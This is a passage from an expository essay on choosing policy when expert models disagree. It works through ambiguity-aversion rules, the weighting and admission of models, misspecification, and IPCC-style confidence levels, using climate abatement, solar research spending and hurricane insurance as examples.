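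The ministry still gives each camp a one-in-three chance of being right. The distorted weights differ from policy to policy, which real beliefs about the climate models would not. Berger and Marinacci describe a second way to arrive at these weights. The exponential version of the smooth model is equivalent to a rule from robust control, a branch of engineering and economics concerned with decisions that hold up when the model is wrong. Under this rule, the ministry imagines an opponent who picks the weights to make the policy look as bad as possible, but who faces a penalty for moving away from the ministry's own weights. The penalty is 1/*k* times the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The opponent's best choice is the distorted weights. For moderate abatement at *k* = 0.05, they give an average of 43.8 and the penalty is 10.0, which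 add up to the certainty equivalent of 53.8.

For a given policy, more ambiguity aversion always shifts the distorted weights towards the camps with lower figures, a result Millner and colleagues take from the economists Gollier and Gierlinger. At moderate abatement, raising *k* from 0.02 to 0.05 reduces camp A's weight from 19% to 5% and camp B's from 27% to 13%, and increases camp C's from 55% to 81%. Whether the ministry then abates more depends on what camp C thinks abatement would achieve.

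### When aversion raises abatement

Millner and colleagues give two conditions that together ensure that any increase in ambiguity aversion raises the best level of abatement. First, at every level of abatement, the lower a camp's expected utility is, the more it expects to gain from a little extra abatement. Second, each camp sees diminishing returns. The ministry's camps fit this pattern, since camp C has the lowest expected utility and gains most (or loses least) from each step, and camp A has the highest and gains least. Extra abatement brings the camps' expected utilities closer together, which an ambiguity-averse ministry will spend money to achieve.

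Their own example has two models. In the first, emissions do not affect the climate, so abatement only costs money. In the second, they do, and the damage will be either high (*d*ᴴ) or low (*d*ᴸ). Abatement raises the probability *π*(*a*) that it will be low. With a starting utility of *u*₀ and an abatement cost of *Λ*(*a*), the expected utilities are

*U*₁ = *u*₀ − *Λ*(*a*) and *U*₂ = *u*₀ − *Λ*(*a*) − *d*ᴴ + *π*(*a*)(*d*ᴴ − *d*ᴸ).

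The cost is the same in both models, so the gap between them is the expected damage in the second, which falls as abatement rises. If cost rises with abatement at an increasing rate and *π* rises at a decreasing rate, greater ambiguity aversion leads to more abatement.

Suppose a hypothetical programme costs 12 points and reduces the expected damage in the second model from 40 to 20. The values under the two models change from 100 and 60 to 88 and 68. With equal weights, the average falls from 80 to 78, so an expected-utility maximiser rejects the programme. At *k* = 0.02, the certainty equivalent rises from 76.1 to 77.0, so an ambiguity-averse ministry accepts it.

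If the camps with the lowest expected utility gain least from abatement, the result reverses and more aversion means less abatement. This can happen when the camps disagree about the cost. Suppose two camps agree that doing nothing has an expected utility of 60. One expects abatement to be cheap and gives it 90, while the other expects it to be ruinous and gives it 45. The average is 67.5, so an expected-utility maximiser abates. A ministry with *k* = 0.02 also abates, because its certainty equivalent for abatement is 62.6. At *k* = 0.05 the certainty equivalent falls to 56.9 and the ministry does nothing, since abatement is now the policy the camps disagree about. Millner and colleagues say that which case holds is an empirical question, but they think aversion may well favour abatement if its costs are less ambiguous than its benefits.

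They add a second example, in which camps disagree about the average damage and abatement removes a share *s* of it at a proportional cost. They conclude that aversion reduces abatement if its average benefit is below its cost. This appears to be a sign error in the 2010 working paper. Let *D* be the average damage and *c* the cost of removing all of it. Maximising their objective gives

1 − *s* = (*c* − *D*) / [*r*(*τ*² + (1 + *ξ*)*τ*₀²)],

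where *r* is risk aversion, *ξ* is ambiguity aversion, *τ*² is the variance of damage within each camp's model and *τ*₀² is the variance of the camps' averages. When *c* exceeds *D*, a higher *ξ* shrinks the share of damage left in place, so aversion increases abatement. When *D* exceeds *c*, the ministry removes all the damage whatever its attitude. This makes sense, because the camps disagree only about the damage, and removing it leaves them nothing to disagree about.

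### Disagreement about the chance of a catastrophe

Millner and colleagues' condition is demanding. The camps must keep the same order at every level of abatement, with each neighbouring pair moving steadily closer. Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, look for something weaker. In their model, society pays for abatement today, and this lowers the probability *p*ₘ(*a*) of a future catastrophe that reduces income from *y*₂ to *y*₂ − *L*. Camp *m*'s expected utility for the future is

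*U*ₘ(*a*) = *u*(*y*₂) − *p*ₘ(*a*)[*u*(*y*₂) − *u*(*y*₂ − *L*)].

The camps disagree only about the probability, so the spread of their expected utilities is proportional to the spread of their probabilities. Berger and colleagues call the variance of the probabilities across camps the degree of model disagreement:

*σ*²(*a*) = Σₘ *w*ₘ [*p*ₘ(*a*) − *p̄*(*a*)]², where *p̄*(*a*) = Σₘ *w*ₘ *p*ₘ(*a*).

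It falls as abatement rises if, on the whole, the more pessimistic camps think abatement reduces the probability faster. For example, experts might agree that strict emission cuts would probably prevent a catastrophe but disagree about what would happen without them. The condition can hold even if the individual curves cross.

Attitude matters in a second way here, because the decision-maker has to compare a known cost today with a disputed benefit later. She adds the discounted certainty equivalent of the future, *C* = *φ*⁻¹(Σₘ *w*ₘ *φ*(*U*ₘ)), to her utility today. The marginal benefit of abatement, before discounting, is then

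[Σₘ *w*ₘ *φ*′(*U*ₘ) / *φ*′(*C*)] × Σₘ *ŵ*ₘ *U*ₘ′(*a*).

The second factor is the average gain under the distorted weights. The first depends on how her absolute ambiguity aversion, *A*(*x*) = −*φ*″(*x*)/*φ*′(*x*), changes with expected utility. For the exponential *φ*, this aversion is constant at *k*, so the first factor equals one. If her aversion falls as expected utility rises, the first factor is above one, and she will invest more in the future simply because people disagree about it. Berger and colleagues call this ambiguity prudence.

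With *φ*(*U*) = ln *U*, for instance, if two equally weighted camps put a policy's expected utility at 40 and 90, its certainty equivalent is 60. Adding one point to both figures raises the certainty equivalent to 61.08, although the gap between the camps is unchanged. With the exponential *φ*, the certainty equivalent would rise by exactly one point.

Proposition 3 of their paper combines the two effects. A decision-maker with constant absolute ambiguity aversion abates more than an expected-utility maximiser if model disagreement falls as abatement increases, and less if it rises. A strictly ambiguity-prudent decision-maker abates more if disagreement falls or stays constant. One whose absolute ambiguity aversion rises with expected utility abates less if disagreement rises or stays constant. In the table, *â* is the ambiguity-averse choice and *a*₀ is the expected-utility choice with the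 same weights.

| Attitude | d*σ*²/d*a* < 0 | d*σ*²/d*a* = 0 | d*σ*²/d*a* > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity prudent, *A*′ < 0 | *â* > *a*₀ | *â* > *a*₀ | Either |
| Constant aversion, *A*′ = 0 | *â* > *a*₀ | *â* = *a*₀ | *â* < *a*₀ |
| Rising aversion, *A*′ > 0 | Either | *â* < *a*₀ | *â* < *a*₀ |

Economists commonly assume constant relative aversion both to risk and to uncertainty about models. Berger and colleagues show that a decision-maker with these preferences is ambiguity prudent only if her coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1. Millner and colleagues note that many writers on climate policy prefer a value above 1. With such a value, her ambiguity aversion rises with expected utility. If disagreement also falls with abatement, the two effects oppose each other and the proposition is inconclusive. In Berger and colleagues' application to a collapse of Atlantic Ocean circulation,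 the prudence effect is tiny and the fall in disagreement determines the result.

The proposition is also a little too general when there are more than two camps. Its proof assumes that if more pessimistic camps tend to expect larger gains from abatement, they still do after *φ*′ gives extra weight to the most pessimistic, which is not always true. Suppose three equally weighted camps put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 30% and 60%, and abatement would reduce it to 1%, 17% and 56%. Abatement lowers the variance from 561 to 534 in squared percentage points, and would lower it steadily if increased in small steps. If avoiding the catastrophe is worth 100 points, abatement is worth 6 points on average. But the most pessimistic camp expects a gain of only 4 points, so a ministry with *k* = 0.05 values abatement at only 5.2. If abatement costs 5.5 points, the expected-utility maximiser buys it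 and the ambiguity-averse ministry does not, contrary to the proposition. The proof holds for two camps, and for any number of camps if more pessimistic camps always expect larger gains from abatement.

Camps may instead agree on the probability of catastrophe at each level of abatement but disagree about how large the loss would be. Berger and colleagues show that the stricter condition then always holds, because a camp that expects a larger loss has a lower expected utility and more to gain from each reduction in the probability. A decision-maker with constant ambiguity aversion or ambiguity prudence will therefore abate more than an expected-utility maximiser.

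## Which models and experts belong in the set

Each of these rules starts from a list of camps, which the ministry has to draw up. Suppose a fourth camp, D, thinks abatement would ruin the economy and assigns 60 to no abatement, 45 to moderate abatement and 15 to strong abatement. Or suppose there is no camp D, but three institutes run near-identical versions of camp A's model and the ministry lists camp A three times.

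| Camps on the list | Rule | No abatement | Moderate | Strong | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Equal weights | 60 | 66 | 60 | Moderate |
| A, B, C | Worst case | 10 | 36 | 48 | Strong |
| A, B, C, D | Equal weights | 60 | 60.75 | 48.75 | Moderate |
| A, B, C, D | Worst case | 10 | 36 | 15 | Moderate |
| A, A, A, B, C | Equal weights | 76 | 75.6 | 64 | None |
| A, A, A, B, C | Worst case | 10 | 36 | 48 | Strong |

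Adding camp D gives strong abatement a new lowest figure, so a ministry that chooses by the worst case switches to moderate abatement. Even if the ministry thinks D's evidence is far weaker than the other camps', it can't act on that opinion once D is on the list. A ministry that weights the camps equally keeps moderate abatement, though the lead over doing nothing shrinks from 6 points to less than 1. Repeating camp A doesn't change the lowest figures, so the worst-case choice stays the same. But it raises A's share of the total weight from one third to three fifths, which is just enough to make the equal-weights ministry do nothing.

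Repetition cannot affect the alpha rule either, but adding camp D can, because moderate abatement then has both a higher best figure and a higher worst figure than strong abatement, so no value of alpha favours strong. Both changes can affect the smooth ambiguity model. At *k* = 0.05 the ministry originally chose strong abatement, and either change makes it choose moderate, though after the repetition the margin is under 0.1 points. With this model the ministry can at least give camp D a low weight, but if the other camps share the rest equally, a weight of little over 3% is enough to change the decision.

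### Tests for admission

The ministry could admit only models that fit the data. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science* describes a dispute about how strongly such a fit supports a model. Elisabeth Lloyd argues that past data confirm many climate models. Wendy Parker replies that every climate model is known to be wrong somewhere, so we should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. A model might predict global temperature well and rainfall badly. On her view, the ministry needs a separate set for each decision, because a model that is adequate for choosing an emissions target may not be adequate for planning flood defences.

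Modellers also adjust uncertain parameters until the output matches observations. If they then cite the same observations as evidence for the model, some of the agreement comes from the adjustment. Many scientists and philosophers therefore want a model to match data that wasn't used to build it. But Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl argue that the logic of confirmation allows the same data to be used for both adjusting a model and confirming it.

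A good track record is of limited use in choosing models and experts, because high emissions would take the climate beyond anything instruments have recorded. A model tuned to a world with an ice-covered Arctic may fail once the ice has gone. The camps in the ministry's table disagree mostly about severe warming, so two of them could have equally good track records and still disagree about the policy.

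The independence of the models in a group determines how much weight the group should get, while fit and past performance help the ministry decide whether to consider a model at all. A near-copy of a good model is still a good model, but it adds little evidence.

Finally, the ministry could measure how far each camp's distribution lies from a reference distribution and leave out the camps that are far from it. It can always do this because the test needs no new data, but it may exclude a camp whose distribution differs because that camp noticed something the others missed.

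### Climate models as a test case

Climate scientists have faced the question of which models belong in the set in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, which gives modelling groups standard experiments so that others can compare the results. By 2020 its sixth round, CMIP6, had 89 model versions from 35 groups, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even models from separate institutions often share assumptions and algorithms.

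The simplest treatment gives every model equal weight, which climate scientists call "model democracy". If 30% of the models show more than 4°C of warming, that outcome gets a probability of 30%. But the collection consists of whatever models the groups happened to have built, and nobody designed it to cover the possibilities evenly. In its 2013 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) made a rough allowance for this by calling the range containing 90% of the models' results for global temperature only "likely", which in IPCC usage means a probability of at least 66%. This wording allows up to a 34% chance of an outcome outside the range, compared with 10% from the raw count.

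Agreement between models is hard to interpret. Lloyd thinks it supports at least core claims, such as the claim that the world warmed in the twentieth century. Parker is more doubtful that it supports interesting predictions, because models that share the limits of today's computers and scientific understanding are bound to share some errors.

A more modest approach treats the models' results as outcomes that nobody can rule out, without assigning them probabilities. The spread of results is then a lower bound on the uncertainty, because a modeller who looked for extreme behaviour might widen it. This is a problem for the worst-case rule, because the worst model in the collection is only the worst that somebody has built, and it may be better or worse than the worst case the ministry should worry about.

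CMIP6 then produced "hot models", several of which had climate sensitivities above 5°C, higher than any model in the previous round. In its 2021 report the IPCC drew on physical understanding, instrument records and ancient climates as well as the models, and judged that sensitivity was likely between 2.5 and 4°C and very likely between 2 and 5°C. For global temperature, it combined the models' projections with observed past warming and its own estimate of sensitivity instead of reporting their plain average. It also described many regional changes at a given level of warming, such as 2°C, instead of at a given date. A hot model reaches 2°C too early but may still describe a 2°C world fairly well, which is Parker's point about purposes.

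The IPCC therefore gave the hot models less influence without declaring them impossible, since "very likely" leaves up to a 10% chance of a value outside the range. A ministry that weights its camps can copy this approach directly, but one that plans for the worst case has to either include a sensitivity of 5.5°C in its set or exclude it.

### Limiting the weight on any expert

Athanassoglou and Bosetti (2014), in *Setting environmental policy when experts disagree*, look for something between these two positions. They start from equal weights, as regulators often do, and let the weights vary, but only up to a certain distance. With *N* experts, they consider every set of weights for which

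√( Σₘ (*w*ₘ − 1/*N*)² ) ≤ *b*.

When the limit *b* is 0, all experts get equal weight. At its maximum, √((*N* − 1)/*N*), one expert can get all the weight. The alpha rule then combines each policy's lowest and highest expected utility within the limit.

The limit also caps the influence of any group. The total weight on *n* of the *N* experts cannot exceed

*n*/*N* + *b*√( *n*(*N* − *n*)/*N* ),

or 1 if that is smaller. With 14 experts and *b* = 0.25, a single expert can have at most 31% of the weight and a group of three at most 60%.

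For a small enough *b* the minimum and maximum have a simple form. Write *Ū* for a policy's average with equal weights. Its score is then

*V* = *Ū* − (2*α* − 1) *b* √( Σₘ (*U*ₘ − *Ū*)² ),

which is the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Every camp affects this score, including camp B, which the ordinary alpha rule ignored. On the original table with alpha at 1, the ministry chooses moderate abatement until *b* reaches about 0.26 and strong abatement above that. As with the urn bets, alpha affects the score only through a product, here (2*α* − 1)*b*, so the ministry's choices cannot reveal alpha and *b* separately.

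Athanassoglou and Bosetti apply the method to European Union spending on solar energy research, then about $165 million over five years. In a survey in 2010 and 2011, 16 European experts had estimated the probable cost of solar electricity in 2030 if spending stayed the same, rose by 50% or doubled. Athanassoglou and Bosetti used 14 experts' answers, because the other two had given contradictory probabilities. They took the benefits from an integrated assessment model, in which solar electricity was worth nothing to the EU if it cost more than 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, $29 billion if it cost 6 cents and $112 billion if it cost 4 cents. The table gives the net payoffs in billions of dollars, with the lowest and highest figures for *b* at its maximum.

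| Spending on solar research | Lowest | Equal weights | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −3.7 | 1.4 | 22.7 |
| Up 50% | −5.5 | 7.8 | 33.3 |
| Doubled | −7.4 | about 20 | 70.9 |

Doubling the budget is the best choice for nearly every combination of *b* and alpha, and the 50% increase is never the best. Unchanged spending is best only when both *b* and alpha are very high. Based on the figures in the table, with no limit on the weights, alpha would have to exceed about 0.93 for unchanged spending to be best.

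The lowest figures are the costs of the three programmes, because for each level of spending at least one expert saw essentially no chance of a useful fall in price. A pure worst-case rule over all 14 experts would therefore have picked the cheapest programme.

As spending rises, the experts' cost forecasts move closer together, but the payoffs they imply spread further apart. The payoff climbs steeply once the cost drops below about 7.5 cents, so small differences between low cost forecasts produce large differences in payoff. The experts' payoffs differ most for doubling the budget, but that option still ranks first because its average payoff is so much higher.

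Athanassoglou and Bosetti report that the ranking is robust to using different subsets of the experts, with a notable exception. When only the answers of experts 4, 6 and 9 are used, doubling the budget is never the best choice and a 50% increase usually is. A survey with more experts like these three could have supported a different budget.

The limit on *b* doesn't solve the problem of repeated models, because it starts from equal weights. With *b* = 0.3 and alpha at 1, the ministry chooses strong abatement from the original table. If it lists camp A three times in the table, the starting point moves towards camp A and the ministry goes back to moderate abatement.

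A tight limit (a small *b*) also rules out the possibility that one expert is entirely right. Athanassoglou and Bosetti give the example of one expert who says a container of water is freezing and another who says it is boiling. With a small *b*, the decision-maker would never consider how her plan would do if the water were certainly boiling. They worry that she would treat the water as tepid, which isn't quite right, because an equal blend of the two opinions gives even odds of freezing and boiling and no chance of tepid. They suggest a larger *b* for such cases. They also offer the method as a sensitivity analysis for readers who distrust ambiguity models altogether: if small changes in *b* alter the decision, the experts' weights deserve more thought.

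### When every model may be wrong

So far the ministry has assumed that one of its camps, or some blend of them, is right. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, recall an example from monetary policy that shows how wrong this assumption can be. The economists Cogley and Sargent described the US central bank as averaging three models of inflation from 1960 onwards. Economists had not yet invented two of the three, so Cogley and Sargent gave each of those a starting weight of 1%, although a real central banker in 1959 could not have given them any weight.

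Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, distinguishes concern about misspecification from ordinary ambiguity. A decision-maker facing ambiguity expects that enough further evidence would lead her to settle on one of her models, whereas one concerned about misspecification doesn't, although she still takes the models seriously enough to use them.

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a way to act on the worry, and Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, derived a general version from axioms. In the previous section an imaginary opponent changed the weights on the camps. Here the opponent can change the probabilities inside each camp's model, at a price of *λ* times the relative entropy between the new probabilities and the camp's own. For camp *m*, the result is

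*Ũ*ₘ(*a*) = −*λ* ln Σₛ *p*ₘ(*s*) exp(−*u*(*a*, *s*)/*λ*),

and the policy's score is the lowest of these figures. The lower *λ* is, the more the decision-maker fears that the models are wrong. As *λ* grows without limit, the formula turns into the ordinary worst-case rule. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe the altered distributions as a "protective belt" around the scientific models. Nobody believes in them for their own sake, and they count for less the further they are from the set.

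The method matters most when the camps agree. In the earlier example, cutting emissions gives a sure utility of 85, while waiting gives 100 if climate sensitivity is moderate and 0 if it is high. If every camp puts the chance of high sensitivity at 5%, waiting has an expected utility of 95, so all the rules described so far favour it. With *λ* = 50, the score for waiting falls to 86.1 and the government still waits. With *λ* = 40, the opponent raises the chance of high sensitivity to 39%, which gives an expected utility of 60.9 plus a penalty of 21.3. The total of 82.2 is below 85, so the government cuts emissions. Cutting is sensible if the government suspects that the camps agree because they share an error.

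With one agreed model, however, ranking policies by this formula is the same as maximising the expected value of −exp(−*u*/*λ*), which is ordinary expected utility with more risk aversion. The government's caution reflects distrust of its models only if it would use a higher *λ* for odds it trusted, such as those of a roulette wheel.

*Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, a chapter of an online book on Hansen's website, uses separate penalties for doubts about the weights and doubts about the models. In the original version of the example, one camp says 5%, the other says 35% and both have equal weight. Waiting has an average score of 80. A penalty of 50 on changing the weights, which is the smooth model with *k* = 0.02, lowers the score to 77.8. Adding a penalty of 100 on changing each camp's probabilities lowers it to 68.7.

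If the two penalties are equal, the formula depends only on the blended probability of 20%, not on whether the camps disagree. A ministry that wants to treat disagreement differently from chance therefore has to distrust its weights and its models to different degrees.

None of this determines whom the ministry should admit. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues take the set of models as given, and adding camp D would still lower the score of strong abatement. The belt also cannot bring in an outcome that every camp rules out, however low *λ* is, because relative entropy becomes infinite if the opponent gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability in the original model.

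### Degrees of membership

Dominitz and Manski want to replace the sharp line between what is in the set and what is out with a degree of membership, between 0 and 1, for every possibility. They also add an unlabelled "residual" possibility for whatever nobody has thought of. Unlike probabilities, degrees of membership do not have to add up to one, so the ministry can raise camp C's without lowering any other camp's.

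If the ministry multiplies each camp's figures by its membership and adds them up, it is back to weighted averaging, since dividing by the total turns the memberships into ordinary weights. If it multiplies and then takes the worst case, a camp it almost dismisses can determine the decision. Suppose the ministry gives camp A a membership of 0.1 and the others 1. Camp A's figures become 10, 9 and 7, which are now the lowest for every policy (tied for lowest under no abatement). The ministry therefore chooses no abatement, as camp A wanted. If camp A's membership is 0, every policy scores 0. Dominitz and Manski reject weighted worst cases for this sort of reason, because a possibility with no membership should have no effect.

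Weighting the regrets works better. With full membership for all three camps, minimax regret favoured moderate abatement. If camp A's membership falls to 0.3, its weighted regret from strong abatement falls from 30 to 9. The largest weighted regret is then 10 for strong abatement and 12 for moderate, so the ministry chooses strong. Weighting also lets camp D enter gradually. At a membership of 0.2, it doesn't change the choice, but at 0.3 its weighted regret from strong abatement is 13.5, and the ministry returns to moderate.

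The approach suits the earlier minimax-regret study of climate policy by DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, which assumed that one of six climate models was correct. Dominitz and Manski say there is no justification for that assumption. A planner could instead give each of the six a degree of membership and keep some for the residual. They admit that the planner may find it hard to quantify the residual, and they have not yet tested whether real decision-makers can, or would want to, supply such numbers.

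She also has to specify how the policies would perform in a situation nobody has described, and Dominitz and Manski suggest setting bounds on this. Suppose the ministry is choosing only between moderate and strong abatement, with full membership for camps A, B and C. The largest regret is 12 from moderate and 20 from strong, so it prefers moderate. Now suppose it believes any surprise would favour strong abatement by between 0 and 60 points. Under the residual, moderate abatement then has a regret of up to 60 times the residual's membership, so the ministry switches to strong if that membership exceeds one third. Dominitz and Manski see this as one way to make the precautionary principle exact. But the result depends on the bounds, because if a surprise could also favour moderate abatement by up to 60 points, the two policies would tie whenever the residual's membership was above one third.

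## Decision rules built on stated levels of confidence

Degrees of membership, like the weights in the smooth ambiguity model, require the ministry to express its trust in each camp as a number. The IPCC instead grades its findings in words. Its current guidance, from 2010, gives authors two scales, one of which consists of ten likelihood terms that each stand for a range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
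|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The other scale has five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. A team of authors chooses a level by considering the amount, quality and variety of the evidence, and how well the sources agree. Authors can apply both scales to one statement. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments*, cite the finding that 1983–2012 was likely the northern hemisphere's warmest thirty-year period in 1,400 years, with medium confidence. This means that the probability was judged to be 66% or more, with medium confidence in that range. A likelihood term given alone implies high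 or very high confidence.

### What expected utility does with a confidence term

The IPCC's sixth report, from 2021, is still its current assessment of climate sensitivity. Its best estimate is 3°C, with 2.5 to 4°C as the likely range and 2 to 5°C as the very likely one. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a philosophical paper on the two scales, notes that the IPCC had only medium confidence in the upper end of the very likely range.

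Suppose a government uses expected utility to decide whether to prepare for a climate sensitivity above 5°C. The IPCC's finding, stated with medium confidence, allows any probability up to 10%. The government needs a single probability, so it picks 5% and multiplies the loss by that. The confidence level does not enter the calculation. The government could allow for it by raising the probability to 8%, but it would then act exactly as if the IPCC had given 8% with very high confidence.

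The philosopher John Broome recommends keeping to expected value and estimating the probabilities as well as one can. Bradley and colleagues reply that when a lot is at stake, policymakers may reasonably refuse to rely on the guesses needed to turn a range of probabilities into a single number.

The smooth ambiguity model would let the government distinguish a well-supported estimate of 5% from a poorly supported one, but it requires numerical weights. The IPCC's confidence scale is ordinal, so it ranks high confidence above medium without specifying by how much. Bradley and colleagues also doubt that someone who struggles to settle on precise probabilities would find precise weights any easier.

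### Hill's confidence model

In 2013 Brian Hill proposed a model that needs only the order of the confidence levels. The decision-maker begins with a small set of priors, her best estimates, and places it inside larger and larger sets:

*L*₀ ⊂ *L*₁ ⊂ … ⊂ *L*ₙ.

A decision maker holds a probability statement at a given level of confidence if it is true under every prior in that level's set. Higher confidence requires less precise statements. For example, she might put tomorrow's chance of rain at 40–60% on her best estimates, 30–70% at the next level and 10–90% at the level above that.

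The decision-maker next decides how much confidence the decision requires. Bradley and colleagues compare boarding a bus without a ticket with building a nuclear plant near a town. Each has a small, imprecise chance of a bad outcome, and the plant's gains and losses could be those of the bus ride multiplied by 100,000. Expected utility and the worst-case rule would then treat the two decisions alike, because multiplying all the utilities by the same number never changes the choice under either rule. In Hill's model, the decision-maker can board the bus on her best estimate but require more confidence before she approves the plant.

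In Hill's model, a function *D* assigns each decision a confidence level according to its stakes. The decision-maker then applies an ordinary rule for ambiguity to the set of priors at that level. With the worst-case rule, she compares the policies' lowest expected utilities over that set. If she has only one set, this is the usual worst-case rule, and if that set contains a single prior, it is expected utility. The exponential version of the smooth ambiguity model also becomes more cautious as the stakes rise, but by penalising the camps' disagreement more heavily rather than by taking more priors into account.

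### Climate sensitivity as nested sets

Bradley and colleagues explain how to turn IPCC findings into such sets. The priors in the smallest set must satisfy every finding on the question, whatever its confidence level. Those in the next set need to satisfy only the findings with higher confidence, and so on. In its 2021 assessment of climate sensitivity, the IPCC had high confidence in the likely range and the lower limit of 2°C, and medium confidence in the upper limit of 5°C. The largest sets compatible with the assessment are as follows.

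| Confidence required | What each prior must satisfy | Chance of sensitivity above 5°C |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | At least 66% between 2.5 and 4°C, and at least 90% between 2 and 5°C | 0–10% |
| High | At least 66% between 2.5 and 4°C, and at most 10% below 2°C | 0–34% |

In an example with invented figures, a town is choosing between two designs for a pumping station. The standard design loses 100 points of utility if climate sensitivity is above 5°C and nothing otherwise. The reinforced design loses 15 points in either case. A national government faces the same choice for a sea barrier, with losses 1,000 times larger.

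The town requires only medium confidence. The worst prior in the medium-confidence set gives a 10% chance of high sensitivity, so the standard design scores −10 and the reinforced one −15, and the town builds the standard station. The government requires high confidence. The worst prior in the high-confidence set gives a 34% chance, so the standard barrier scores −34,000 and the reinforced one −15,000, and the government builds the reinforced barrier. An expected-utility maximiser who put the chance at 5% would choose the standard design both times, as would anyone who used the worst-case rule with the medium-confidence set for both decisions.

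The government's choice depends heavily on what the IPCC left out. The 34% figure is what remains after assigning 66% to the likely range, and perhaps none of the IPCC authors would believe a curve with that much probability above 5°C. If they had added that the chance was below 14% with high confidence, the government would have built the standard barrier. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that the published findings limit the sets but don't fully determine them.

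### Reporting at more than one level of confidence

Their main proposal, that the IPCC answer the same question at two levels of confidence, would narrow the gap. They found no case in which it had done so. It could have done this for the chance of a climate sensitivity above 6°C, which its 2013 report called very unlikely with medium confidence. In their illustration, the chance is below 10% with medium confidence and below 20% with high confidence. A town could use the first figure and a national government the second.

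IPCC authors currently choose one confidence level for each finding, and the guidance doesn't tell them how to trade confidence against precision. Bradley and colleagues argue that this choice involves a value judgement, because it may suggest to readers which set of probabilities to use. They would like policymakers to tell the authors at the start of an assessment which levels their decisions require. They accept that the IPCC cannot report every finding at every level, and suggest using more than one where the evidence allows and the results would be informative.

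*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* rejects the proposal, objecting mainly to the step in which the authors sort probability curves into sets. If each curve described a possible objective chance, confidence could be the authors' probability that the true curve was in the set. But the spread in climate-sensitivity curves comes mostly from incomplete knowledge. Each curve could instead describe what someone might reasonably believe given all the evidence, but hardly any such curves exist. In 2020, Sherwood and colleagues made one of the first attempts to build one, and scientists have no principled way to rank the alternatives.

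Most published curves use only part of the evidence, so sorting them would not help. Suppose two independent lines of evidence each reduce the chance of a sensitivity below 2°C from 50% to 10%. Together they reduce it to about 1%, but averaging the two curves or taking the worst case gives 10%. This objection applies not only to Hill's model but to any rule that treats such curves as competing estimates when they are separate pieces of evidence.

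Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, reply that they never committed to a particular way of producing the confidence judgements, and that the IPCC used a version of the disputed procedure in its sixth report. They also defend trading precision for confidence, and attribute the opposition to a form of Bayesianism they consider too strict for the IPCC's work. Their first point is a defence of the sets in the table above, which come from the IPCC's overall judgement rather than single studies. But sets made this way are as wide as the wording allows, which is how the government arrived at 34%.

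### Hurricane models

Insurers also have to choose between models that disagree. In *Environmental Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Roussos, Bradley and Frigg adapt the confidence approach to collections of models and apply it to pricing hurricane insurance.

Roussos (2020), in *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty*, explains his doubts about averaging the models. An insurer that weights them by past performance needs a scoring rule, a formula for grading forecasts, and he argues that the choice of formula conceals a value judgement. Suppose one model's forecast is wrong by one hurricane in each of five years, while another's is right in four years and wrong by three hurricanes in the fifth. If the insurer adds up the errors, the second model has the lower total, 3 against 5. If it squares them first, the first model has the lower total, 5 against 9. Which formula is better depends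 on how much the insurer minds an occasional large mistake.

With nested sets, an insurer only has to say which models it trusts more. Suppose it has six models and groups them in order of trust. Under the worst-case rule, it will not sell cover for less than the highest expected payout given by any model in the set it uses.

| Models in the set | Yearly chance of a payout | Lowest price for $1 million of cover |
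|---|---|---|
| The two it trusts most | 10–12% | $120,000 |
| The best four | 8–16% | $160,000 |
| All six | 5–25% | $250,000 |

The insurer could use the first row for a single house and the last row for a contract large enough to bankrupt the company. If the six models give 10%, 12%, 8%, 16%, 5% and 25%, weighting them equally gives about $127,000 per million for both the house and the contract.

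The price therefore depends on how many models the insurer includes. Bradley, in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, complains that existing theories mostly take the size of the set as given, when the insurer has to work it out. Roussos discusses ways to build the sets with and without an identified centre to start from. A dispute between camps is more like the case without one, because the camps disagree about where the centre is.

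Hill's model also implies that the least trusted scientific models matter only in the biggest decisions, where they may determine the choice. Lipscomb and colleagues (2025) recommend something close to the opposite for adapting to climate change. They would act on a scientific claim only after a diverse group of experts had judged the evidence strong enough. They conclude that, by this standard, planners should not have acted on an influential study that projected rapid sea-level rise from retreating Antarctic ice. Under Hill's model with the worst-case rule, a government building a costly barrier might have to take that projection into account unless it could rule it out with high confidence. The two approaches therefore place the burden of proof on different sides. Lipscomb and colleagues worry about wasted investment and "whiplash" if a new result fails to hold up, while Hill's decision-maker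 worries that the result might be right.

### Who sets the stakes

In Hill's model, the decision maker's utilities determine the stakes, and a "cautiousness coefficient" converts the stakes into a confidence level. The IPCC provides neither the stakes nor the coefficient, and Bradley and colleagues think it shouldn't. The nested sets represent only beliefs and the coefficient represents only an attitude, so the model preserves the division of labour that Hill wanted between scientists and society.

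Somebody still has to choose the coefficient on behalf of people in different places and times, and the model includes no rule for choosing it. In the example of the two designs, the choice must switch from standard to reinforced at some project size, even though the extra cost is always 15% of the possible loss. An official who wants the reinforced design can get it by persuading colleagues that the project is just above that size.

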